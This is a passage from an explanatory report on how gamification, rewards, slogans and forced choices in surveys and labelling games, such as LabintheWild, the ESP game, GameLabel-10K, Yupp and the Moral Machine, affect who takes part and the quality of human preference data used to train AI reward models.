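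Feelings of freedom, capability and connection to others explained much more, 15% to 31%. But respondents rated these feelings and the survey in the same questionnaire, and someone in a good mood might rate everything highly. So this part of the study can't show that making people feel more capable would make them enjoy a survey more.

The experiment doesn't show whether the game changed the weights, which is what matters most for preference data, because none of its five research questions compares them. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the game simplified some of the weighting tasks and adapted them to the story. The story could also have influenced people directly. Someone playing a candidate who has just met ten campaigners may try to please them all, and may care more about looking consistent than a citizen would.

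Aubert and colleagues also cite a conjoint experiment, a type of survey in which people judge products that differ in several features at once. Respondents found it motivating to give their preferences, but gamifying the survey brought no further benefit. If people already find AI answers interesting to compare, gamifying the comparisons could also bring no further benefit.

### Why the results conflict

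Some of the disagreement comes from the word "gamification". Keusch and Zhang found that researchers use it for anything from a reworded question to a survey set in a fantasy world. People can understand an emoji on a rating scale at once, but they have to learn a new interface before the first question if the survey has an avatar and a story, so the two designs probably affect completion differently.

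Most experiments also change many features at once. Mavletova's game had a story, an avatar, mini-games, progress reports and new ways to answer, so comparing it with plain text can't show which of these mattered. In *Gamification is Working, but Which One Exactly*, Mazarakis and Bräuer tested a progress bar, a narrative, feedback and badges both separately and in combination. Their 505 participants could answer up to 190 multiple-choice questions and were told to continue only while they enjoyed it. This design can identify which feature keeps people going, but answering more questions is weak evidence of answering carefully.

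The measured benefit of a game also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a plain-text survey attributes every improvement to the game, including those that come from better graphics. The benefit is much smaller when the comparison is a well-designed visual survey. In both the energy survey and Mavletova's experiment, the visual version brought much of the game's benefit, and a visual survey costs far less to produce.

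Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions by asking about the same design in different ways. Research Live's *Lipstick on a pig* describes industry research suggesting that most people find animated surveys and slider bars no more appealing than plain surveys, and that these features may put some people off. Yet participants who had to take such a survey rated the experience more highly. Studies also measure attention differently. One counts repeated answers, another asks people how attentive they were, and a third checks whether they clicked on a particular word. A feature could easily improve one of these measures without affecting the others.

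Finally, a game has to suit the people who play it and work on their devices. The jigsaw in India may have helped those who found it easy and discouraged those who didn't. In Mavletova's experiment, children skipped the most questions in the gamified version, but the difference disappeared when she left out questions that needed Flash, a browser add-on. Some apparent reactions to gamification are therefore reactions to software that doesn't work well. Students and children may also be more open to games than the general public, which would help explain why the Swiss survey had worse results.

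### When a rewritten question measures something else

Designers often rewrite a survey's questions to make it more entertaining. In Research Live's *More than a game*, market researchers describe asking people how happy they would be to wear a brand's name on a T-shirt, instead of how much they liked the brand. Their more engaging questions drew two or even three times as much feedback, and people spent longer on their answers. But however carefully people answer the T-shirt question, their answers partly reflect how they want to look. Someone can be devoted to a brand of toilet cleaner without wanting its name on a T-shirt, or happily wear the name of a sports car they would never buy.

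A promised reward can also affect what people say. The market research magazine Quirk's compares a standard question about the importance of various city features with a gamified question about a city's restaurants, which offered to tell people "what kind of person you are". The gamified version had a higher completion rate, but people who expect to learn what kind of person they are may answer as the person they would like to be. Another rewrite asked people to match cities to descriptions and told them "SPEED COUNTS!" It also raised completion, but it encouraged people to rush, which survey researchers usually try to prevent.

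In other cases, playful wording gets more of the same information. Quirk's also reports a test in which people named more of the brands they knew when the question sounded like a game. Nearly all the extra brands were well known, the ranking hardly changed, and just as many people could not name any. Most likely, people had been stopping before they ran out of brands, and the new wording reduced this satisficing. But the totals rose so much that a company could not compare them with results from earlier years. Developers who redesign a rating page halfway through a project may have the same problem if they combine old and new labels.

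Cechanowicz and colleagues found that game elements compromised people's answers in some cases, and they corrected these problems without losing the motivational benefit. Ackehurst and Polvere reported that the different versions of that survey produced similar data. Game elements therefore don't have to distort answers, but designers need to check whether they do. For instance, a five-second limit could favour the brand that comes to mind first over the one a person would choose after some thought.

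The personality test by Triantoro and colleagues may contain a more extreme example. Their table shows a correlation of 0.925 between being assigned the game and scoring as agreeable. With random assignment, the correlation should be near zero, because a few minutes of play can't make students much kinder. Either the two versions measured agreeableness very differently or there is an error in the analysis. In both cases, it would be unwise to treat scores from the game and the ordinary survey as interchangeable.

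Changing the context of a question can also make the answers more valid. Ackehurst and Polvere discuss the possibility that a game could recreate the situation in which people make a choice, and so bring their answers closer to what they would actually do. For example, a person choosing groceries in a simulated shop might answer more realistically than someone filling in a grid. So whether rewriting a question helps depends on what the researcher wants to know.

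Making a question more entertaining could also change how raters judge AI answers. Suppose a rating site replaces "Which answer is more helpful?" with "Which chatbot won this round?" Raters might enjoy the new question more, read both answers to the end and pass every attention check, yet choose the wittier or more confident answer because they think that is what "won" means. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn to predict which chatbot raters think won, rather than which answer they find more helpful. Developers could check for this by randomly giving some raters the original question and seeing whether they chose different answers.

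## Who takes part when a task is offered as fun

An interface can change the results of a rating task by changing who arrives and who stays, even if nobody answers differently because of it. Researchers call this selection. If younger people tend to like one chatbot and older people another, a rating page that looks like a game could favour the first chatbot by attracting younger raters.

Age affects which chatbots people like. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and chose between them. Across 28 chatbots, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55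 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that who takes part matters. They did not test whether a more entertaining page attracts different people.

### Five reasons for volunteering

The most detailed evidence on what attracts people comes from LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take short experiments and get a personal result instead of payment. Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017), in *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, studied 7,674 of its visitors. They first asked 178 people why they had come and sorted the replies into five motives: boredom, fun, comparing themselves with others, learning about themselves, and helping science. Visitors then rated how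 much each motive applied to them on a five-point scale. Ratings of different motives were only weakly correlated, and people usually had several motives at once.

The visitors had chosen one of three experiments. In the first, they rated the look of websites, each one twice. In the second, a test of thinking style, they picked the two related words out of three. In the third, a test of colour vision, they identified the orientation of 84 images.

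Jun and colleagues measured carelessness in three ways. They put an attention check on the consent form, an instruction to click on the last word of a sentence. At the end, they asked four questions about how enjoyable the task had been, one of them reverse-worded, and counted anyone who gave four identical answers as straight-lining. They also recorded who dropped out.

The table uses odds ratios to show how each motive was related to these outcomes. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1.44 means each extra point on the motive scale multiplies the odds by 1.44, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fall with each extra point.

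| Motive | Failing the attention check | Straight-lining | Dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Fun | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Helping science | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Learning about oneself | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Jun and colleagues report that all five motives for taking part had a statistically significant link with straight-lining. Only boredom had a significant link with the attention check, and only boredom and helping science had one with dropping out. The link between boredom and dropping out disappeared when they accounted for age and gender. Younger people were more likely both to be bored and to leave.

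Boredom and fun therefore went with opposite behaviour, although a designer might easily treat bored people and people looking for fun as the same audience. If someone had a 10% chance of straight-lining at the lowest boredom rating, that chance would rise to about 19% at the highest. The same move on the fun scale would lower it from 10% to about 5%. The attention-check result is smaller than it sounds, because only 7.6% of people passed and one extra point of boredom lowers that rate to about 5.4%.

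The researchers also added the check late, so they have results for only 1,999 people, about 150 of whom passed. It was on a consent form, which many people skip even if they go on to do the task carefully. The straight-lining measure is imperfect too, because identical answers can be sincere. These questions were about enjoyment, so a bored visitor who found the experiment neither fun nor dull might choose the middle answer four times. Some of the difference between bored and fun-seeking visitors may therefore reflect how much they enjoyed the task rather than how carefully they answered.

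People who were more motivated by comparing themselves with others were less consistent when they scored the same websites twice, which is the most worrying result for preference data. The effect was weak, with a standardized coefficient of 0.09, meaning that a person one standard deviation higher on this motive had a gap between their two ratings that was 0.09 standard deviations larger. No other motive affected consistency. But in the colour test, where each image had a right answer, people who wanted to compare themselves with others were slightly more accurate (0.06), as were those who came for fun (0.07) or to help science (0.08).

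Jun and colleagues suggest that competitive people may have tried to give the answers that would score best instead of reporting their real taste, and so could not reproduce those answers later. They did not test this explanation, and wanting to see how one compares is not quite the same as wanting to win. If the explanation is right, competition could help on tasks with a known answer but do harm on tasks that ask for the rater's own taste. Choosing the better of two poems by a chatbot is largely a matter of taste, so it is closer to rating websites than to the colour test.

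On LabintheWild, all five motives brought people in without payment, but some were associated with careful answers and others with careless ones. This complicates a popular argument for making data collection more enjoyable. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should rely more on people's own interest in a task, for instance through games, because depending on payment alone can lower quality. It gives the example of Wikipedia, whose unpaid contributors produce some of the best human-written data.

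Jun and colleagues did not assign motives at random, so their results cannot show that making visitors less bored would make them more careful. People also reported their own motives, and did so after choosing an experiment. Having just clicked on an invitation to compare themselves with others, someone might have rated that motive higher.

### What the slogan attracts

The three experiments had different slogans on the LabintheWild homepage and drew people with different mixes of motives. The thinking-style experiment invited people to "find out" how their style compared with others'. Each one-point increase in interest in learning about oneself multiplied the odds of choosing it over the other two by 1.64. The website experiment promised a comparison with "people around the world" and drew more people who wanted to compare themselves or help science. The colour test used the slogan "Can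 we guess your age?" and drew more people who wanted to have fun. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and length, so the slogans may not have caused the differences in motives.

*Framing Effect* (August, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) tested slogans more directly. When people finished a LabintheWild experiment, the site suggested two more, each with a randomly chosen slogan. Of the people who saw "Support research on the way we think!", 2.9% clicked, compared with 11.5% of those who saw "Do you think like others?" for the same experiment. Slogans that appealed to science did worst on average, but playful slogans did not always do well. For an experiment on memory, 14.5% clicked on "Can you decode an alien language?" and only 4.2% on "Can you predict the weather?"

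August and colleagues found that slogans about learning something about oneself, such as "Are you a super color perceiver?", drew people who were more motivated by boredom. These people rated boredom as a motivation at 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for people who clicked on slogans about fun and 3.09 for slogans about comparison. The researchers found no differences in age or gender. They had trouble sorting the slogans into types, so the labels "fun" and "self-learning" are rough.

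Together, the two LabintheWild studies suggest that slogans have only a small effect on carelessness through boredom. A difference of 0.43 points in boredom, at an odds ratio of 1.2 per point, would raise a 10% chance of straight-lining to about 10.7%. Slogans had a much larger effect on the number of participants. The better slogan for the thinking-style experiment attracted four times as many people. That trade might be reasonable for a project that needs labels quickly. August and colleagues recommend rotating several slogans so that no single motive dominates.

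### Who stays

After people start a task, their decisions to continue or stop further change who is in the sample. In August and colleagues' experiment, participants who went on to another study had rated every motive except boredom higher than those who stopped. Gamified surveys can lose many participants, as the Swiss wastewater game did, and those who leave may have different preferences from those who finish.

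*Non-monetary incentives in online experiments* (Vinogradov and Shadrina, 2013) describes an unpaid online experiment with 1,000 people in which those who finished made different choices from those who quit early. In the first part, participants imagined winning a prize for drawing a ball of a certain colour from one of two urns. One urn held 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Among the 765 people who completed all four parts, 74% chose the urn with known odds, close to the results of earlier laboratory studies. Among the 219 who answered the first part and then quit, only 59% did.

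The researchers think some of the quitters answered at random, which would pull the quitters' result towards 50%. About six in ten quitters would have had to do so to bring 74% down to 59%. Quitters may also have been less bothered by unknown odds. In a later version with a chance to win £100, the gap was smaller (64% against 57%) and could have been due to chance.

Developers should remove the labels of people who leave early if those people are guessing, but not if they have different tastes from the people who stay, because that would hide preferences the model ought to learn. A voting site keeps the votes of people who vote once and never return, so a feature that makes keen visitors stay longer will gradually shift its results towards their tastes.

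### A game built for research

The German app Who Knows, a game that psychologists designed to collect judgments, is an example of how such games select their players. Players watch a video of about 30 seconds in which a stranger introduces themselves. They answer five questions about the stranger, such as whether the person gets out of bed as soon as the alarm rings, and then find out what the person actually said. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) describes the game's points, medals for perfect rounds, and levels, which run up to "Mindreader" and "Guru". Players must complete a survey about themselves to continue after ten rounds, and another after thirty.

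By autumn 2024, people had opened 9,671 accounts and made more than 700,000 judgments. Most of the players who described themselves were women, and most were highly educated. The volunteers who built the OpenAssistant dataset also earned points and levels, but the 270 who answered a survey were mostly men. So game elements do not attract one type of person, and the subject and the publicity also matter. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large share of Spanish messages in OpenAssistant to prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community who promoted the project.

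Rau and colleagues worried that a game might make people less serious. Friends might play together or pass the phone around, and players might rush through a survey to unlock more rounds. The researchers added a button labelled "it wasn't me" and asked people whether researchers should use their answers. Players used the button to flag 0.8% of rounds. They declared serious 91.1% of the answers about their background, 93.7% of the responses to the first longer survey and 96.3% of those to the second.

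These figures are reassuring only if careless players admit to being careless. Someone in a hurry to unlock the next round has little reason to carefully read a question about honesty. The rise from 91.1% to 96.3% may also be partly due to selection, because some players quit when they reached a survey, and the less serious ones may have been among them.

The judgments themselves are better evidence, because they reproduced several known findings. For example, players expected men to fit stereotypically masculine descriptions 70% of the time and women 52% of the time. The game data therefore contain real information about how people form impressions. But a gap that large would still appear if a fair amount of the play were careless, so we cannot use it to estimate how much was.

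Since the app asks about age, gender and education, researchers can partly correct for its unusual mix of players by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This works only for characteristics the app records and players who answer. About 3,900 people also gave their reasons for playing, so researchers could check whether bored players judge strangers differently from curious ones.

The French government's chatbot-voting site cannot make such corrections because it did not record who its voters were. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 250,000 votes from people who received no pay, badges or rankings and did not need an account, which made it easy to take part. Leaving out game elements did not make the sample representative. Termignon and colleagues say that the site's users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and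 that publicity through schools and institutions reinforces this.

### When a few people supply half the labels

Projects that let people contribute as much as they like often get a large share of their data from a few enthusiasts. The average player of Who Knows completed 19.6 rounds, but most played only a few and a handful played several hundred, up to 791. In a mobile game that collected image preferences, 16 of 188 players supplied nearly half the labels (Zhou, 2024, *GameLabel-10K*).

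Unequal participation can reverse a result even when everyone is honest and attentive. Suppose 100 people compare short chatbot answers with long ones. Ninety are occasional visitors who rate ten pairs each, and ten are enthusiasts who rate ninety pairs each. The enthusiasts happen to prefer long answers.

| Raters | People | Labels per person | Total labels | Labels preferring the short answer |
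|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visitors | 90 | 10 | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| Enthusiasts | 10 | 90 | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100 | | 1,800 | 720 (40%) |

Raters prefer the long answer in 60% of the labels, but counting each person equally lowers that share to 44%, because the enthusiasts are only a tenth of the group. A reward model trained on the 1,800 labels would learn to score long answers higher, although most of the raters usually prefer short ones.

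Heavy users also make the data less informative than the number of labels suggests, even if their tastes match everyone else's on average. When most of the uncertainty comes from differences in taste between people, statisticians can estimate the effective number of raters by squaring the total number of labels and dividing by the sum of each person's squared count. If 90 people rate 10 pairs each and 10 people rate 90 each, the result is 1,800² / (90 × 10² + 10 × 90²) = 36. These 100 people provide about as much information about the average preference as 36 people who each rated the same number of pairs.

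One remedy is to average each person's answers first and then average across people. Ghafouri and colleagues did this when they measured how inconsistent raters were, and the results differed from the ordinary average by less than one point on their 100-point scale. Heavy users evidently made little difference in that case, but developers have to compare the two averages to know whether the same is true of their own data. Equal weighting has a drawback, since a visitor who clicked once without reading counts as much as someone who made ninety careful comparisons. Averaging by person also requires knowing which labels came from the same person. A site without accounts, such as compar:IA, keeps only short-term session identifiers, so an enthusiast who returns every day may look like many people.

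## Points, leaderboards and rewards for raters

Some people rate far more than others because a project rewards them for it. A rater who is twenty labels short of a prize has a reason to keep going, while a casual rater far down the leaderboard gains nothing from one more label. Points and prizes can also change which labels people give, depending on what they have to do to earn them.

If a site pays 10 cents per comparison, a rater who spends a minute on each one earns $6 an hour, and a rater who clicks after ten seconds earns $36. This rewards speed, although the site's operators want careful judgments. Midjourney's free hour for its busiest raters has the same weakness.

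A site can reward accuracy only if it knows which answer is right. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) sorts labelling questions by how much room they leave for opinion. An objective question has one correct answer. A purely subjective question, such as one about the rater's own background, has no wrong answers. A partly subjective question has several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one. For example, people may disagree about whether someone in a photo is wearing fashionable clothes, but it would be wrong to answer that there is no one in the photo.

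Most comparisons of AI answers are probably partly subjective. If one answer names the wrong president, a rater who calls it more accurate has made a mistake, but when both answers are correct and one is friendlier, a rater can sincerely prefer either. A site has no answer key for choices like that, so it has to reward something else it can measure, such as the number of labels, the rater's speed or agreement with other people.

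The volunteer projects OpenAssistant and Aya rewarded people for the volume of their work and for other volunteers' approval of it. This approval took the place of an answer key. Rewarding it discourages careless writing, but also encourages people to write what other volunteers like, which may not be what is most accurate.

### Points for agreeing with another player

Suppose a game shows two chatbot answers, A and B, to pairs of players who can't talk to each other. If both choose the same answer, each gets 10 points. If 60% of the other players prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all of them vote honestly, a player who prefers B will earn an average of 4 points by voting for B and 6 by voting for A.

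Players who prefer A already earn the most by answering honestly, so only the minority has a reason to switch. If half of the minority switches, A's share rises from 60% to 80%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39, so a reward model would greatly overestimate how much people like A. If the whole minority switches, its preference disappears from the data.

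Real players rarely know these percentages, so they have to guess what others will choose. If they guess that most people like long answers, even players who prefer the short answer may click on the long one, which can then win although most players like it less. This is directional error, and it reinforces itself because each click on the long answer makes it the safer choice for everyone else.

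The best-known game to reward agreement collected descriptions rather than preferences. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish introduced the ESP game in 2004 to get people to label pictures on the web for fun. The game shows two strangers the same picture. Each types words, and the first word they have in common becomes a label. A pair has two and a half minutes for 15 pictures and gets the same number of points for every match, with bonuses after five, ten and fifteen. A scoreboard lists the top players. One player wrote in Science News that they hoped to be in sync with an invisible partner, "all the better to rise on the list of top players".

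By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played the ESP Game and produced more than 50 million labels, according to Jain and Parkes (2013) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*. But many of the labels were obvious, and Jain and Parkes used a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, players choose how much effort to make and in what order to type words. A low-effort player thinks only of common words, such as "dog", while a high-effort player may also think of "retriever". If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, "dog" is the better choice because the partner is more likely to type it.

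The model has an equilibrium in which both players make little effort and type the most common words first, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A player does best with low effort even if the partner makes a high effort. The model therefore predicts dull labels even from players who could easily do better.

In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2007) showed how predictable the labels were by writing a program that played without looking at the picture. It matched its human partner on 69% of pictures. On pictures with at least one word that was off-limits because earlier players had already agreed on it, the program matched its partner 81% of the time. It could do this because many labels could be predicted from the ones already there. For instance, 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

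A different scoring rule could help. Weber and colleagues proposed giving more points for labels that are harder to predict. Jain and Parkes found that high effort becomes an equilibrium in their model if rare words earn enough extra points and speed no longer matters. That result assumes that word frequencies roughly follow the pattern in English, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Nobody knows in advance which words suit a new picture, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points later, after more people have played. Google tried a simpler version that gave more points for more descriptive words, but Weber and colleagues' analysis suggested that the difference in points was too small to change the labels much.

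An obvious label in the ESP game is usually still true, because the picture is the only thing both players can go on. But a rater who votes for the answer most people like misreports their own preference if they prefer the other one. Matchin, a later game, avoided this problem by showing two players a pair of pictures and asking each to choose the one their partner would prefer, with points for matching votes. Players could then answer honestly and still try to win, but their votes recorded what they believed about other people's taste.

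Knowing what most people prefer is enough for some purposes. Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, in *Learning Consensus Opinion*, used a labelling game to collect preferences between image-search results because they wanted a single ranking that most people would accept. A search engine that shows everyone the same results can use such a ranking, but a chatbot that should suit people with different tastes also needs to learn what the minority prefers.

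Games have also produced useful preference rankings. In Google Research's *Gamification for Improved Search Ranking for YouTube Topics* (2012), people played a game in which they voted between pairs of videos. For four of five topics, fewer than 1,000 votes produced a better ranking than YouTube's existing search. Google Research attributed this partly to the game's incentives, and also to the use of pairs and to asking people for their opinions instead of only watching what they did. Comparing the game with ordinary search can't separate these causes, so an equally simple voting page without points might have done as well.

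### Scoring rules that reward honest opinions

Researchers have designed scoring rules under which people earn the most by giving their honest opinion, even though nobody can check it. One approach awards more points for matching another player on the less popular answer. Suppose players believe, before reading anything, that another player has a 60% chance of preferring A. The game then awards 10 points for a match on A and 15 for a match on B.

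Once players have read the answers, their own reactions give them a clue about everyone else's. Someone who likes A may now think there is a 67% chance that another player does too. Someone who likes B may lower that chance to 50%. If they expect the other player to be honest, these are their average points:

| Player's real preference | Points for choosing A | Points for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
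| A | 67% of 10 = 6.7 | 33% of 15 = 5 |
| B | 50% of 10 = 5 | 50% of 15 = 7.5 |

Both players now do best by being honest. But the rule only works if people treat their own taste as a clue to other people's. A player who likes B and still thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player prefers A expects 6 points from either choice, so honesty no longer has an advantage. The designer also has to know roughly what players believed beforehand, and players have to trust that others are honest. Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If everyone agrees to click B every time, each player gets 15 points a round, which is more than honest players earn.

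The best-known rule of this kind is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The designer no longer has to know what people believed beforehand, but the method needs many respondents who start from similar beliefs and update them rationally. Raters also have to answer an extra question for every comparison, which may tire them.

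Jin, Carman and colleagues note that designers of rules for awarding points base their guarantees of honesty on assumptions about how workers behave. A bored player on a phone may not fit those assumptions. The rules also can't give raters a real opinion if they don't have one, however many points are on offer.

### Rewarding accuracy in lung-ultrasound labels

When experts can supply an answer key, a game can reward accuracy directly. Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, tested this with DiagnosUs, a phone app whose users compete for cash prizes by labelling medical data. Players drew B-lines, streaks that can indicate congestion in the lungs, on frames from lung-ultrasound videos.

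Five experts marked 400 frames. The researchers used 200 of these as practice frames and the other 200 as test frames, and the app showed players both kinds in random order. After each practice frame, the player saw the experts' lines and a score for how closely their own lines matched. The test frames gave no feedback. The practice scores determined a player's place on the leaderboard, and in each of two contests, the top players who had labelled at least 75 frames shared a $100 prize. Players could not tell in advance which frames would count towards their place, so they had a reason to be careful with all of them.

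Over 60 hours, 214 players submitted 21,154 opinions, 13,939 of them on test frames. For each test frame, the researchers combined only the five opinions from the players with the best recent practice scores. The final labels therefore came from 1,000 opinions, about 7% of those on test frames, submitted by 46 players.

These labels agreed with the experts' consensus better than a typical single expert did. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely the lines matched the position of the reference lines, the crowd scored 0.755, while individual experts, each compared with the other four, scored 0.643. The crowd also came closer to the right number of lines. Part of this advantage comes from combining five opinions, which cancels out individual mistakes, so a panel of five other experts would have been a tougher comparison. Individual players improved with practice, and their scores came close to those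 of the average expert.

The study supports the claim that a game can produce expert-level labels for this task. It does not show how much the game elements contributed, because nobody labelled the frames without them. The feedback may have taught players the task, the prizes may have made them try harder, or the researchers may have found the best 46 people. Three of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app, and two of them own part of the company.

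### Rewarding accuracy in GameLabel-10K

Zhou also hid questions with known answers among the others, but in a task that collected preferences. Players of Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game about historical wars, could normally earn in-game currency by watching advertisements. In 2024, Zhou replaced some of the advertisements with a rating task. Players read a short description, saw two AI-generated images and chose the one that matched it better. The project collected more than 16,000 labels from 188 players in three weeks, at an estimated cost of $8 in lost advertising revenue.

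About 6,000 of these labels were on gold items, rating tasks with a known right answer. To make a gold item, Zhou paired an image made from the description with one made from an entirely different description. Players labelled five pairs at a time and earned currency based on their accuracy on the gold items alone. The app permanently sent players who did badly back to the advertisements and gradually showed fewer gold items to those who did well.

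The players' mean accuracy on gold items was 74%. The app quickly removed the worst players, so the average label came from someone with an accuracy of 83%. Guessing gives 50%, so if players guess whenever they don't recognise the right image, an accuracy of 74% means they recognise it only 48% of the time, and 83% means 66%. These are poor results for a question with such an obvious answer. Zhou suspects that many players did not read the description closely and suggests a timer to stop people from answering too fast.

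Players had to keep rating to earn more of the currency, which may help explain why 16 of them supplied nearly half the labels. One person labelled more than 2,000 images.

Zhou initially let players choose "tie" but removed the option after a brief trial because some players picked it by default, even when one image was clearly better. Labellers in the earlier annotation experiment rarely chose "don't know", so people may be more likely to avoid making a judgement when they are rating to earn game currency. Without the "tie" option, a player who sees no difference still has to choose an image, and the database records that choice as a preference.

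### Why accuracy on gold items does not validate preferences

Both games based their rewards on about a third of the labels. The table shows how much more those labels could reveal about the rest in the ultrasound study.

| | Lung ultrasound | GameLabel-10K |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 214 | 188 |
| Labels that counted towards rewards | 34% | About 38% |
| Task on the checked items | Draw the B-lines | Spot the image that belongs to the description |
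| Task on the other items | Draw the B-lines | Choose between two images made from the same description |
| Could players recognise the checked items? | Not in advance | Probably, as one image did not fit |
| Reward | Leaderboard place and cash | In-game currency |

In the ultrasound study, players did the same task on practice and test frames, so someone who did well on one would probably do well on the other. Experts had also marked the test frames, so the researchers could confirm this. In GameLabel-10K, a gold item tests whether a player can tell a picture of an alien from a picture of something else. The result is little help in predicting which of two alien pictures the player would choose, or whether they would make the same choice the next day.

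Players may also have been able to recognise the gold items. Two images made from the same description often look alike, while the images in a gold item usually have nothing in common. A player who noticed this could judge the mismatched pairs carefully, tap at random on the others and still earn the full reward. Zhou doesn't report anyone doing so, but it would not have shown up in the accuracy scores.

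Gold items are still useful for removing people who cannot or will not do the easy part of the task. A rater who passes them is more likely to be reading the descriptions, but may still make hasty or arbitrary choices on the other items. Scoring those choices against the majority would not solve this, because raters would again earn more by guessing what others will choose.

Zhou trained an image generator on the images that players preferred and found that it followed descriptions better, which is the best evidence that GameLabel-10K contains real information. The paper supports this finding with example pictures, not a measured score. Image quality fell, but by a similar amount when Zhou trained the generator on its own images without using the players' choices, so bad labels were probably not the cause.

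### Cash for comparing chatbots

The startup Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, paid people to compare chatbots. It showed users two answers to each prompt and asked them to choose one and give a reason, such as clarity or accuracy. After each round of feedback, users scratched a digital card to reveal a reward. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports that a card was usually worth 0 to 250 credits, and that 1,000 credits were worth $1. Users also spent credits on each prompt. They could cash out up to $10 a day and $50 a month.

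Yupp meant to pay for quality, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), better feedback earned more credits. The reviewer at Tom's Guide found it hard to tell what determined the payments, which seemed random, but noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more. This is one person's impression, and the prompts and answers also differed from round to round. If it is right, Yupp was giving users a reason to tick "creative" or "accurate" whether or not they had thought about it. Random rewards also make it difficult for users to learn that careful feedback pays better, and if they don't see that connection, the obvious way to earn more is to rate more.

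The reviewer made $6 in about half an hour. At 25 cents or less per card, that would take at least 24 cards, or one every 75 seconds, unless bonuses made up part of the total. At that speed, a user would have little time to write a prompt, read two answers and compare them.

People who rate for money also have a reason to study the payment system. Soon after the launch, an anonymous author published *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) for "degens", slang for people who take big risks on cryptocurrency. It advised them to avoid "mindless repetition" and said that Yupp rewarded rich, consistent data and exploration of its features. Some of that advice could improve the labels. But a rater who tries to look consistent may repeat an earlier judgment instead of making a new one, and a developer would struggle to tell repeated judgments from new ones. The guide does not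 show how many users followed its advice.

Yupp has shut down. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that its founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed the lack of a strong product-market fit, meaning too few customers wanted what it offered. The site stayed open until April 15, 2026 so users could download their data. The newsletter Failory argues that the idea made sense in 2024 but that the market had moved on by early 2026. Neither account attributes the closure to the quality of the votes, so it is not evidence that payment lowered that quality.

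Amazon is also scaling back Mechanical Turk, the best-known site for small paid tasks. Wright (2026) reported in *Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* that the site would stop accepting new users on July 30, 2026.

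## Forced choices and quick votes in collecting public values

Points and prizes can influence which option people pick, but designers also influence the result by choosing which options to offer. A rating page may have two buttons and no way to answer "equal" or "unsure". It may record a tap without asking for a reason, show one item at a time, or promise a personal result to share with friends. These design choices make a task quicker and often more pleasant. They matter most for questions about values, because there is no answer key to check for mistakes.

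The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. Its designers tried to learn what people want machines to do from millions of clicks on one of two outcomes. Chatbots are trained on the same kind of data, though the Moral Machine was not used to train one.

### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its website as a "serious game". A visitor sees two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows them which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how their priorities compare with other people's. They can share this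 summary on social media.

Each session had two dilemmas about each of six factors: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma was completely random. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site went online in June 2016, and more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Awad and colleagues say ordinary survey methods could hardly have reached so many places, and that they relied on the site going viral.

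They then estimated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared. Being the younger group raised that chance by 49 percentage points. Since visitors had to spare exactly one group, this means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. The preference for staying on course was only six points, or about 53% to 47%. The strength of these preferences varied by country. For instance, the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster that included Latin America.

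These figures, and therefore the ranking of the nine preferences, depend partly on which pairs the site showed. The dilemmas about gender always set men against women. If half of them had instead set women against women or men against men, gender could not have affected those choices. Awad and colleagues expect that adding such pairs in equal numbers would halve the measured effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, and increase those of swerving, sitting in the car and crossing illegally.

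### Who played and what the page did to their answers

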